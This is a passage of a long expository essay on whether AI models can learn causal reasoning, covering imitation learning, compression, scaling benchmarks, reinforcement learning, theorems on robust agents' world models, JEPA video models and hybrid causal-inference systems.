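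In another version, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those trained to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations resolved this ambiguity, but wrong ones would have done so just as well, since the agents used whichever feature their explanations described.

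Finally, the researchers turned the game into text for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-token prediction. Its prompt contained four example games, in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could then experiment in a new game and act on the result even when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the right feature, the model did much worse, especially if texture was the third feature.

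The result therefore holds only if the training data or prompt contains demonstrations of expert experiments and the model is free to intervene when it is used. The web plausibly meets the first condition, since it includes scientific papers and accounts of people debugging programs. Whether the second is met depends on how the model is used. A coding agent can change a line and rerun the program, but a chatbot advising a central bank can't try out an interest rate. Lampinen and colleagues tested only small systems without feedback loops. They also expect active training to give more robust strategies than passive training alone.

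### Whether compression favours true causes

For a chatbot that can't experiment, the remaining hope is to infer causes nobody has stated from patterns in what people have written. A model that gives the next item probability p can encode it in −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so better prediction means a shorter file. The full cost of a theory is

length of the theory + length of the data encoded with its help.

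Suppose we have records of sunshine and ice cream sales from ten towns with different climates, where everyone has Ana's tastes. The theory that sun causes ice cream purchases needs 12 numbers to describe them. Ten are how often the sun shines in each town, and the other two are the 0.9 and 0.25 chances of a purchase with and without sun, which are the same in every town. The theory that ice cream causes sun needs 30 numbers, because each town needs its own three for how often people buy ice cream and how often the sun shines on days with and without a purchase. All three differ between towns. For example, 29% of ice cream days are sunny in a town with 10% sunshine, but 97% are in a town with 90% sunshine. Using the same numbers for every town would shorten the false theory but add prediction error, which would grow with every day of data.

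Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, make this argument precise for programs that reuse mechanisms across settings. They suggest that it may apply to language models, which have to fit a large part of the internet into a finite number of parameters. Storing a single rule that things on earth fall at 9.8 m/s² takes less space than storing it separately for apples in Europe and iron balls in Asia. If models keep improving with scale, they may have to store reusable rules like this.

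They call the result "algorithmic causality" and do not claim that it recovers the true causal graph. The result also depends on how the chosen coding scheme measures length. As the data from a fixed set of towns grows without limit, the saving of 18 numbers becomes negligible next to the length of the data. Any program that gives the right probabilities then does about equally well, so the original ambiguity returns.

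Compression does little to identify causes when conditions never vary. In the lamp example, "X := U, Y := X" is exactly as long as "X := U, Y := U", and both predict the record equally well. With a hidden cause, compression may even favour the wrong theory. If a gene caused both smoking and cancer, the theory that smoking causes cancer could still be shorter, and further records of who smokes and who falls ill might never offset that advantage. The argument is most convincing where conditions have varied a great deal and people have written down what happened, but it gives no assurance about a cause that nobody has recorded.

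### Whether causal ability grows with scale

Larger models do answer more causal questions correctly, but the gain depends on the question. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, wrote three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 short passages. One asked for a cause or effect described in the passage, one for the result of a new action, and one for what would have happened if something had been different. They kept only cause-effect pairs that strong models did not recognise without the passage, which makes it harder to succeed by recalling facts. Guessing would score 20%. The Qwen3 family of models, without worked examples in the prompt, scored as follows:

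| Parameters | Stated causes and effects | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64% | 31% | 26% |
| 4 billion | 87% | 53% | 43% |
| 8 billion | 86% | 64% | 51% |
| 14 billion | 88% | 68% | 52% |
| 32 billion | 87% | 72% | 61% |

Models stop getting better at finding stated causes and effects at 4 billion parameters, while the other two abilities are still improving at 32 billion. This is good evidence that scale helps, although larger models also read better in general, and we can't separate that from causal ability using the table.

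Scale can also change which answer a model favours. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tested 21 models on whether one true statement explains another. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters recognised only 12% of the valid explanations because it nearly always answered "no", while larger models leaned towards "yes". On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, scores generally rose with size but levelled off between 0.50 and 0.58.

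Such habits make it harder to interpret progress between model generations. *CausalT5k* (2026) measured how often models mistake a correlation for the effect of an intervention, and the rate fell from 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 3.7% for GPT-5.2. But the correct verdict was negative in all 1,360 cases, so a model could also improve by becoming more sceptical. On a separate set of 100 counterfactual claims in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 20% of the invalid claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo, and it answered "conditional" 92% of the time.

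Size also affects what a model can gain from further training. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, gave models complete causal graphs with all the probabilities and trained them with reinforcement learning to calculate answers. A model with 3 billion parameters was too weak at such reasoning to benefit. Models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters improved on questions about associations and interventions, and larger models were generally better at applying what they had learned at one level of the ladder to the others.

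The right training text, however, can make up for a model's smaller size. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write structural causal models as computer programs, often with nonsense words for variables. The researchers then ran the programs to get correct answers to causal questions. Models trained on these questions did better on unfamiliar medical material, and they outperformed larger models from the same family that lacked the training. Developers can therefore generate causal text to supplement what people have written. But here too the prompt supplied the causal model, so the training taught models to reason from known mechanisms, not to discover unknown ones.

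Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested whether training on the results of interventions teaches a model whether an effect is positive or negative. Xun trained small models on numerical records from artificial worlds and tested them where a hidden confounder made X and Y correlate negatively although raising X raises Y. When the prompt contained only observational records, increasing the share of interventional examples in training from 0 to 100% did not make the models better at predicting the sign of the effect. This is unsurprising, since observational records alone may not reveal it.

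More surprisingly, the models also struggled when the prompt included experiments on X. With two observational records and two experimental ones, a model trained entirely on interventional examples got the direction right in 18 of 50 worlds and reversed it in 19. A model trained and tested with only experiments in its prompts got 41 right and reversed 4. The first model had also learned to use experiments, since it got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds when Xun deleted the observational records from its prompt without retraining it. A larger model, with 0.93 billion parameters, still reversed the direction in 32% of worlds with mixed evidence, compared with 6% when its prompts contained only experiments. These models never learned language and are tiny by current standards, so larger language models may handle the conflict better. Their training data often contains such conflicts, because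 the web mixes reports of correlations with reports of experiments on the same subjects.

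## The case that a model must act to learn what its actions do

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of this game learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Both facts are true, and no one without the expert's knowledge could predict the records better.

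When the model plays without being told where the prize is, it imitates the expert by opening each box with probability 0.5. If it opens box 1, it predicts a prize with probability 1, even though the true chance is still 0.5. It makes this error because the prize was inside in every record where the expert opened box 1.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error a self-delusion. The location of the prize is a confounder, because it determines both which box the expert opens and what the expert finds. The expert's choice is therefore evidence about the location, but the model's own choice isn't. If L is the location and A the choice, then

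P(L = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1,

P(L = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(L = 1) = 0.5.

A longer game makes the damage clearer. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it on 60% of turns and each of the others on 10%. A model that has learned these probabilities, but doesn't know which machine is best, plays machine 3 and wins nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability it should assign to machine 3 being the best depends on how it treats its own choice:

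| | Probability that machine 3 is the best |
|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% |
| After losing, with the choice treated as evidence | 33% |
| After losing, with the choice treated as an intervention | 8% |

If the model treats its choice as evidence, it becomes more confident in the machine even after losing, because an expert would probably have had a reason to play it. Ortega and colleagues simulated 20 turns of this game three times with each method. Two of the three runs that treated choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine, and one of them played the same machine 19 times although it paid out only 5 times. With choices treated as interventions, all three runs ended up mostly playing the best machine.

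A language model's actions are its own words. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu and repeats the claim after a customer corrects it. In the training text, people who described a menu had usually read it, so a model that treats its own guess like their sentences will take the guess as evidence of what the menu contains. The effect is small if the conversation already reveals what an expert would know, for instance because somebody has pasted in the menu.

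### What the remedy requires

The remedy is for the model to update on the results of an action but not on its own choice to take it. In their words, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". This takes causal knowledge, because the model must know that the prize was in place before anyone chose a box. If opening a box caused the prize to appear there, the model would be right to treat the choice as evidence of the prize's location.

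Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train a model to do this, called counterfactual teaching. The model chooses an action, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done. Training makes the expert's action more probable, but the interaction continues from the action the model chose. The model therefore learns what to do after actions it took without knowing the hidden facts.

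The method needs an expert who can answer at every step. A fixed collection of demonstrations is not enough, even if it contains every possible sequence of moves. Once the model departs from one record, its trainers cannot simply continue with another, because the prize may have been in a different place when the other was recorded. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning such behaviour from demonstrations alone an open problem. One stage of NVIDIA's pipeline, in which teacher models comment on a student's text, resembles this method, but a teacher that sees only that text lacks the hidden knowledge the method depends on.

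Reinforcement learning avoids the problem in the two-box game without an expert or a causal graph. If the model opens boxes without knowing where the prize is and trains on what it finds, its choices are independent of the prize's location, as they are with Ana's coin. Half of them fail, so the model learns the correct probability of 0.5.

The model loses this advantage if developers train it to predict only the records of attempts that found the prize. In those records, a prize follows every choice, as it did in the expert's games, so the model again learns to expect success. Ortega and colleagues find a related flaw in methods that ask a model for the actions typical of records with a good outcome. Choosing the outcome in advance gives the model false information about hidden facts.

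### When more information makes an imitator worse

An imitator can also fail by relying on the wrong input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model that learns to drive from recordings can predict braking very well from the light. But the light is an effect of braking, so a model that brakes only when the light is on will never start to brake.

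Training favours this mistake because the wrong rule can match the driver's actions more often. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes ten times, for ten frames each. The rule "brake if the brake light was on in the last frame" fails only at the start and end of each braking period, so it is right on 98% of frames. A model without access to the brake light has to rely on pedestrians and red traffic lights instead. It might be right on only 95% of frames, but it would drive much more safely.

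The researchers found the same effect in experiments. In Atari games, for example, imitators played worse when the screen also showed the player's previous action, even though this information helped them predict the player's next move. To correct this, the researchers trained a policy that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs. They then used a few trial runs, or questions to an expert, to find out which inputs mattered.

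These were small networks trained only by imitation, so we can't infer from the results how often current agents make this mistake. A coding agent could still make it, since its transcript includes its own earlier commands. Reinforcement learning should help here too, because an agent that only repeats itself will often fail the task and receive a low score.

### What a robust agent must have learned

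The examples so far show imitators going wrong. There are also theorems about what an agent must have learned if it reliably does well.

In the example of the panel with two lamps, suppose an agent earns $1 for correctly guessing whether lamp Y is on. Before each guess, somebody holds lamp X on with probability q, and otherwise holds lamp Y off. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. If Y copies X, then Y is on with probability q, and the agent should switch from guessing "off" to guessing "on" once q exceeds 0.5. If the coin controls both lamps, Y is on with probability q/2, which never exceeds 0.5, so "on" is never the better guess.

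Anyone who sees only a perfect agent's guesses can therefore tell the two wiring plans apart. More generally, if the agent switches at q*, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5/q*. An imperfect agent's guesses give a slightly less accurate estimate. Its regret is how far its expected winnings fall short of the best possible. If Y copies X and the agent's regret is at most 5 cents, it might switch as late as q = 0.525, which would give an estimate of 0.95 instead of 1.

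Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study agents facing distribution shifts produced by local interventions, which change one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, and by random mixtures of these interventions. They prove that, for almost all decision tasks, if an agent has no regret under any such shift, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the payoff, including variables the agent cannot observe. If the agent has a small regret, its choices determine an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

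They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. If the doctor knows about the treatment and makes good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms. The same would be true of a medical AI.

Richens and Everitt's theorem has to be combined with the causal hierarchy theorem to support the case that a model must act. The first shows that a robust agent needs a causal model, and the second shows that passive data alone almost never determine one. Richens and Everitt accept this limit, noting that no agent can learn a causal model that is not identifiable from its training data. But their theorem applies however the agent learned, whether by experimenting or by reading the wiring manual.

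*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) trains a model on demonstrations recorded under deliberate interventions. Stronger interventions improved both the model's recovery of causal mechanisms and its accuracy in new conditions. Together with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that imitators can learn to experiment, this suggests that a model needs data from interventions but may not have to make them itself.

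### What an agent with many goals must have learned

The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its environment, just as the bets on the lamps change nothing on the panel. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues instead considered an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment.

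Suppose pulling a lever releases a ball with some unknown probability. We tell a robot to either raise its left arm and then try to get at most k balls from 100 pulls, or raise its right arm and then try to get more than k. If the robot is good at such tasks, it will raise its right arm when k is low and its left arm when k is high. If it switches near k = 80, we can infer that the lever works about 80% of the time.

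Their proof uses choices of this kind to recover a world model, defined as the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. Let n be the largest number of steps in a goal the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, so that δ = 0.1 means it succeeds at least 90% as often. The error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

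For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 6 percentage points when n = 101 and at most 2 when n = 1,001. An agent that achieves a fixed share of the best possible success rate on long enough goals must therefore contain an accurate model, even if it often fails.

A myopic agent, which pursues only immediate results, doesn't need to contain such a model. To choose between pushing and pulling a door, it needs to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover even partial bounds on the probabilities from an optimal myopic agent's choices.

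They also tested agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But the training data came from random actions, so these agents had learned from something close to a randomised experiment.

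A world model of this kind is also less than a full causal model, because it predicts the next state after an action but may not show how variables within one state affect each other. An agent could know exactly what each switch on a panel does to two lamps without knowing whether one lamp controls the other. It would need to know that too in order to cope with somebody rewiring the panel.

### From the theorems to existing models

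The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything and doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided that δ is below one half. With a larger δ, an agent could toss a coin between the two goals every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

The extension to hidden states applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. In such a world, acting at random after the initial choice is good enough, but the agent still has to know which goal is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the true probabilities.

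*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average across a set of test goals, which is closer to how people evaluate real systems. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, one can then approximately infer the effects of the agent's actions from its choices, but generally not counterfactuals. For example, an agent may know that two drugs each cure half of all patients without knowing whether they cure the same patients.

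None of this shows that any existing language model contains a causal model of medicine or the economy, because nobody has shown that a deployed model meets the theorems' conditions. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret under every mixture of interventions on all the relevant variables. The 2025 theorem requires competence at a family of long goals in a finite environment whose rules never change. Every state in that environment must also remain reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible events such as a patient's death. High scores on ordinary tasks are much weaker evidence, since a benchmark covers few interventions and some of its tasks may have simple shortcuts.

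The theorems also concern the model that somebody could work out from an agent's choices, and do not establish that the agent plans with this model or could answer questions about it. Their practical value is clearer for predicting failure, since an agent that lacks the relevant causal knowledge will do badly under some shift or on some long goal.

### Reinforcement learning and causal reasoning

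Researchers have begun to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models better at causal reasoning. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions about the effects of interventions and about counterfactuals. Each question stated the causal relations and the necessary probabilities. After a short initial round of fine-tuning, the researchers compared five kinds of further training:

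| Further training | Standard questions | Questions that require adjusting for a confounder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 39.2% |
| Imitating correct solutions | 70.2% | 53.9% |
| Comparing fixed good and bad solutions (DPO) | 52.4% | 39.0% |
| Learning from fixed good and bad solutions (KTO) | 57.4% | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts (PPO) | 92.1% | 80.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts (GRPO) | 93.5% | 86.5% |

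The two methods that let the model learn from its own attempts did far better than the rest. They also lost little accuracy when the researchers removed the instruction that named the type of calculation. The model trained with reinforcement learning lost about 3 percentage points, compared with 31 for the model trained by imitation. This suggests that the imitation-trained model had learned to follow a cue, while the others had learned more about when each type of calculation applies.

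Comparisons with other companies' models are less informative. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, scored 55.4% on the standard questions, but Chen and colleagues had not trained it on this format. The short initial fine-tuning alone raised their own model's score from 27.2% to 51.0%. On questions about whether a cause was necessary for an outcome, accuracy rose from 1% to 79%. Untrained models may therefore have scored lower partly because they were unfamiliar with the test's conventions.

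Practice improved the model's reasoning from stated causes, as it did in the study by Lu and colleagues, where reinforcement learning also reduced errors such as treating an intervention as an observation. The model's only actions were writing the words of a solution, so it did not learn causes by acting.

As *MInTRL* (2026) describes, reinforcement learning now extends to agents that use tools. The argument fits these agents better, because when one deletes a line of code and a test fails, the training data include the result of its own intervention.

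Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect training of this kind to become the main source of progress. They contrast it with an "era of human data", in which models learn from text people wrote and then from experts' examples and preferences. They predict that new agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning "predominantly from experience". According to The Decoder, this continues Sutton's argument from years earlier that systems that improve themselves with large amounts of computation eventually overtake those built on human intuition.

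The argument is strongest where acting takes little time or effort and the result is clear. For example, an agent can run a program thousands of times and learn things about it that nobody has written down.

### Actions that nobody tried

Reinforcement learning gives direct evidence only about actions the model took, so Pearl doubted that it was enough to predict the effect of combining two interventions. Suppose 40% of patients recover without treatment and 60% recover with either of two drugs alone. An agent that has tried the drugs only separately has no data on the combination, which could cure everyone or kill everyone.

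The actions a model hasn't tried can include ways of reasoning. When Lu and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, they sampled 32 attempts at each question. A strategy that a model uses once in 1,000 attempts has about a 3% chance of appearing in 32, and a strategy that never appears can't be rewarded. They reviewed some of the models' solutions to counterfactual questions and found no attempt, before or after training, to use the standard method, which represents the actual and imagined situations in one graph with the same chance factors in both. On these questions, reinforcement learning did worse than training models to give the answer directly.

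More exploration might not have been enough, though. Describing the method in the prompt barely changed accuracy, so the models apparently couldn't carry it out reliably. The smallest model was too weak to benefit from the training. It stopped calculating step by step, which had rarely worked, and began guessing the answer. Reinforcement learning seems to depend on the model already succeeding some of the time.

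Nayebi notes that theorems of this kind cannot show that an agent must distinguish between states if the difference never matters to its goals. An agent trained on software faults may learn a lot about the effects of changing code without learning anything about drugs. Developers can use simulators to let an agent try a wider range of actions, but a simulated patient responds to a drug according to its programmers' causal assumptions.

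## The case for a different architecture

Some researchers expect that more text and more practice won't be enough without changes to the model itself, but they disagree about which part to change. Causal representation learning focuses on the variables a model uses to describe the world. In Yann LeCun's research programme, the model predicts abstract states that depend on actions, instead of words or pixels. Other researchers leave the language model as it is and use a separate program for causal inference, while others train a network only to estimate treatment effects.

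### Finding variables that can change one at a time

Ana's diary has separate columns for clothes and ice cream, which can serve as variables in a causal graph, but a video has only pixels. Schölkopf and colleagues proposed in *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021) that models should learn suitable variables from such raw data. It should be possible to intervene on each variable without changing the mechanisms behind the others. If most changes in the world affect only a few mechanisms, a model with such variables can relearn those few and keep the rest.

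Suppose a camera films two dimmable lamps whose brightnesses vary independently and follow the same normal distribution. One network describes each frame by each lamp's brightness, and another by the sum and difference of the two. Either pair of numbers is enough to redraw the frame. The sum and difference are also independent and normally distributed, so the statistics of the recording give no reason to prefer either description. But turning down the left lamp changes only one number in the first description and both in the second.

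Recordings of somebody adjusting one lamp at a time would therefore show which description is better. In *CausalWM*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) note that many sets of underlying factors can explain the same observations, and that researchers resolve the ambiguity with interventions, the order of events or known mechanisms. A network designed to find variables that can be changed separately still needs information that passive data may not contain.

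*The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI* (Gupta, Gong and colleagues, 2024) argues that robots and other systems that act in the physical world need causally correct world models, which it calls "veridical". In the paper's example, a robot must open a drawer and put a cup in it. A veridical model predicts that the cup will break if the robot doesn't open the drawer first, and that the cup's colour makes no difference.

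Their argument supports a change of data more clearly than a change of architecture. They argue that predictive models can be causal, because a model trained on the results of active interventions can learn what actions do without an explicit causal theory. They also explain that conventional causal methods fit foundation models badly because raw data lack defined variables, researchers often can't check the necessary assumptions, and each problem needs its own analysis. They suggest some built-in structure, such as representations that keep only what an agent can control, but they found in 2024 that existing causal world models could not generalise across domains and tasks.

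### Predicting abstract states

LeCun left Meta to build world models at a startup called AMI and considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a learned summary of a scene instead of every pixel, so it need not use capacity on details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. According to *VJEPA* (2026), LeCun originally proposed that agents plan with such summaries at several levels of detail and time scales.

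Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained a network with about 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and had the network predict summaries of the hidden parts from the rest. If the network could freely choose the summaries it had to predict, it might give every video the same summary and make perfect predictions. To prevent this, the researchers took the summaries from a slowly updated copy of the network, which the prediction error did not adjust directly.

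Assran and colleagues acknowledge that predictions at this stage "do not directly take into account the causal effect of actions". They therefore froze the network and trained a second one, with 300 million parameters, on under 62 hours of video of a remotely operated robot arm. The second network learned to predict the next summary from the current one and the arm's movement. The data did not include rewards or indicate which attempts had succeeded.

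To use the model, V-JEPA 2-AC, somebody supplies a photograph of the goal. A search procedure then looks for movements a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>T</sub> that minimise

distance(predicted summary after a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>T</sub>; summary of the goal photograph).

The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again. The researchers tried this in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations:

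| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

This is good evidence that a model can learn most of what it needs from passive video and then learn the effects of actions from a small amount of extra data. However, for the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied photographs of two intermediate steps, so the model did not have to work out that it should grasp the object before moving it. They also tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well. Prediction errors also build up over longer plans.

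The robot data were also observational for the model, because human operators had chosen the movements. If the operators had known that some cups were glued to the table and had never tried to lift them, the data would have included only successful lifts, as in the two-box game. This gap in the data matters little when the camera shows nearly everything the operator knows.

Later papers extend this approach. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the frozen video network and trains larger action predictors on data from many kinds of robot. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several world models that work at increasing time scales, as LeCun originally proposed. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains the summaries, the predictor and the choice of actions together. Compared with earlier JEPAs, this raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.

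### Moving causal inference outside the language model

A hybrid system uses a language model for what it does well and leaves causal inference to another program. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue that this division is necessary. They study Corr2Cause, a benchmark in which each question lists the correlations and independences among variables with names like A and B, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows.

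Their "kernel obstruction theorem" concerns predictors that turn a text into a fixed set of features and score it by a weighted sum. Let B limit the overall size of the weights and κ that of the features, and let δ measure how much the features of two texts differ in their proportions. If the features of both texts have the same overall size, the two scores can differ by at most

Bκ√(2δ).

With B = 10, κ = 1 and δ = 0.0002, the scores can differ by at most 0.2. For them to differ by 1, B would have to be at least 50. A list covering d variables has about d<sup>2</sup> entries, but the part that distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one may stay only a few words long as d grows. Roy and Parbhoo conclude that δ shrinks roughly as 1/d<sup>2</sup>, so larger graphs are harder to tell apart.

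Roy and Parbhoo omit the condition of equal size, but the limit can fail without it. If every feature of one text were half that of the other, δ and the limit would both be zero, yet the scores could still differ. The limit also applies to fine-tuned language models only if training barely changes their features, and Roy and Parbhoo leave open whether models that learn new features would avoid the limit. Nor is the limit specific to causation. The same reasoning would apply to any question that depends on a few words in a long text, such as whether one clause of a contract contains the word "not", and language models answer many questions like that.

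Roy and Parbhoo's main example illustrates a different problem. It compares the chain V<sub>1</sub> → V<sub>2</sub> → V<sub>3</sub> with the fork V<sub>1</sub> ← V<sub>2</sub> → V<sub>3</sub>. In both, all three variables correlate, and V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>3</sub> become independent once we know V<sub>2</sub>. The two graphs therefore imply the same independence facts, so no learner could use those facts to tell them apart. Roy and Parbhoo say the graphs produce identical premises but also call them "not Markov equivalent", which is a mistake, since Markov equivalence means implying the same independences. The correct answer is that the facts do not determine whether V<sub>1</sub> affects V<sub>3</sub>.

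Their hybrid first has a language model propose several candidate graphs. A separate program then picks the question whose answer should best distinguish them, such as whether V<sub>3</sub> changes if somebody sets V<sub>1</sub>. The language model answers yes or no, and the program updates the probability of each graph by Bayes' rule. Suppose the chain and the fork start at 50% each, and the program treats each answer as 90% likely to be right. V<sub>3</sub> would change under the chain but not under the fork, so one "yes" raises the chain's probability to 90%, and a second raises it to 98.8%.

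But the "experiment" is a question to the same language model, which has only the same list of correlations, and nobody actually sets V<sub>1</sub>. For the chain and the fork, that list does not contain the answer, so the program may become almost certain because of a repeated guess. Roy and Parbhoo assume that the model answers such questions correctly more than half the time. They argue that it can because "yes" and "no" are easy to distinguish. But a long prompt followed by "yes" differs by only one word from the same prompt followed by "no", so by their own measure of similarity, the obstruction should apply here too.

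Their guarantee about the number of questions is also too strong. For eight candidates and an error rate of 1%, their formula gives at least a 92% chance of finding the true graph after one question. But if the eight graphs are equally likely at first, a single yes-or-no answer can raise that chance to 25% at most. The formula would hold only if every question separated the true graph from all the other candidates at once.

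The loop nevertheless produced large gains on the original benchmark, which has up to six variables. The F1 score, where 100 is perfect, rose from 34.2 to 93.2 for the language model GLM-5.1 and from 26.8 to 72.6 for the much older LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-7B scored 92.0 without the loop after fine-tuning on about 200,000 examples. Checking explicit candidate graphs step by step probably helps a model reason from the listed facts when those facts settle the question. But the loop uses far more computation than a single answer, because it runs for up to 20 rounds and takes a majority vote in each.

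The results for larger graphs are harder to interpret. Roy and Parbhoo wrote 18,000 test questions about 7 to 24 variables, and the correct answer to every one is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%. GLM-5.1 with the loop scored 83.2% in one of their tables and 86.0% in another, while a fine-tuned model with 355 million parameters scored 52.2%. GLM-5.1 scored 62.4% without the loop, so the stronger language model accounts for part of the difference.

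The case for a hybrid would be stronger if the answers came from real experiments, or if the variables had meaningful names and the language model had read about them. The Bayesian program could then use information that the list of correlations lacks.

### Networks trained on simulated causal models

Another approach, used by Do-PFN and CausalPFN (both 2025), is to train a network to estimate treatment effects directly. A program generates many artificial structural causal models. From each one, it produces a table of observational data and, because the equations are known, the result of an intervention. The network learns to predict the result from the table. It can then estimate an effect from a table of real data without further training.

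Such a network can give useful answers even when passive data alone do not determine an effect, because the simulations supply assumptions. For example, Ana's diary without the weather fits both the true model, where shorts have no effect, and the rival model, where the effect is 46 percentage points. If the two models are equally common in the relevant simulations, a network that minimises squared error will estimate the effect at 23 points. If the true model makes up 90% of those simulations, the estimate will be 4.6 points. A longer diary would not change either estimate, because both models would still fit it.

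CausalPFN simulates only worlds in which the recorded variables account for all confounding. A network trained on such worlds should correctly estimate an effect of zero if the diary includes the weather. Without the weather, it would confidently estimate about 46 points. Do-PFN simulates a wide variety of causal graphs and does not ask users to supply one, but the mix of graphs still affects the answer. A network that reports a range of possible effects can at least show that different simulations imply different effects.

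These estimators also need tables with defined variables. They can help an analyst with hospital records, but they do not find variables in video.

### When explicit causal structure has helped

In software, variables and interventions are often well defined. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies agents that work with separate services for orders, payments, inventory and shipping. In past records, payment may come before shipment, either because payment authorises shipment or because a hidden trigger starts both. Blocking the payment would stop the shipment only in the first case.

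Song and Cai used the results of agents' own actions to learn how one service affects another. They found that this causal information helped most when the tools' descriptions already listed preconditions and later effects. In dialogue and storytelling tasks, agents often ignored a plain list of causal links unless a short prompt made it relevant to the decision. Explicit causal structure therefore helped when the data could identify it and the agent received it in a usable form.

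Xu and colleagues built CausalWM, a video model with 16 billion parameters that first predicts a motion map, which shows how each part of the image will move, then the positions of objects in three dimensions, and finally the video itself. Each step can use only the earlier ones. CausalWM is a less direct test than its name suggests, because the researchers chose these variables and their order in advance, and say they do not try to identify unknown causal factors. The order is also more a way of drafting a picture than a causal chain. When a gripper pushes a bottle, the bottle's movement changes both the motion map and the final video, but the motion map does not cause the video.

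CausalWM narrowly led two benchmarks, scoring 66.04 on TriWorldBench against 65.66 for the next model, and 89.9 on the robot section of PAI-Bench against 89.7 for NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super. For TriWorldBench, Xu and colleagues supplied a rendered video of the robot arm's planned movements as the intermediate step. For PAI-Bench, they rewrote the prompts to resemble CausalWM's training captions. CausalWM did worse than Cosmos3-Super on questions about the order of events, scoring 83.9% against 86.6%. Xu and colleagues did not report results for a version trained on the same data without the intermediate steps, so we can't tell how much those steps contributed.

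### The scaling reply

The main reply to all these proposals is Sutton's argument that general methods eventually overtake methods that rely on built-in human knowledge, as they did in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. They could also overtake models with built-in causal variables. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that ordinary text prediction can already train a model to predict consequences, for example when a transcript contains a command followed by its output.

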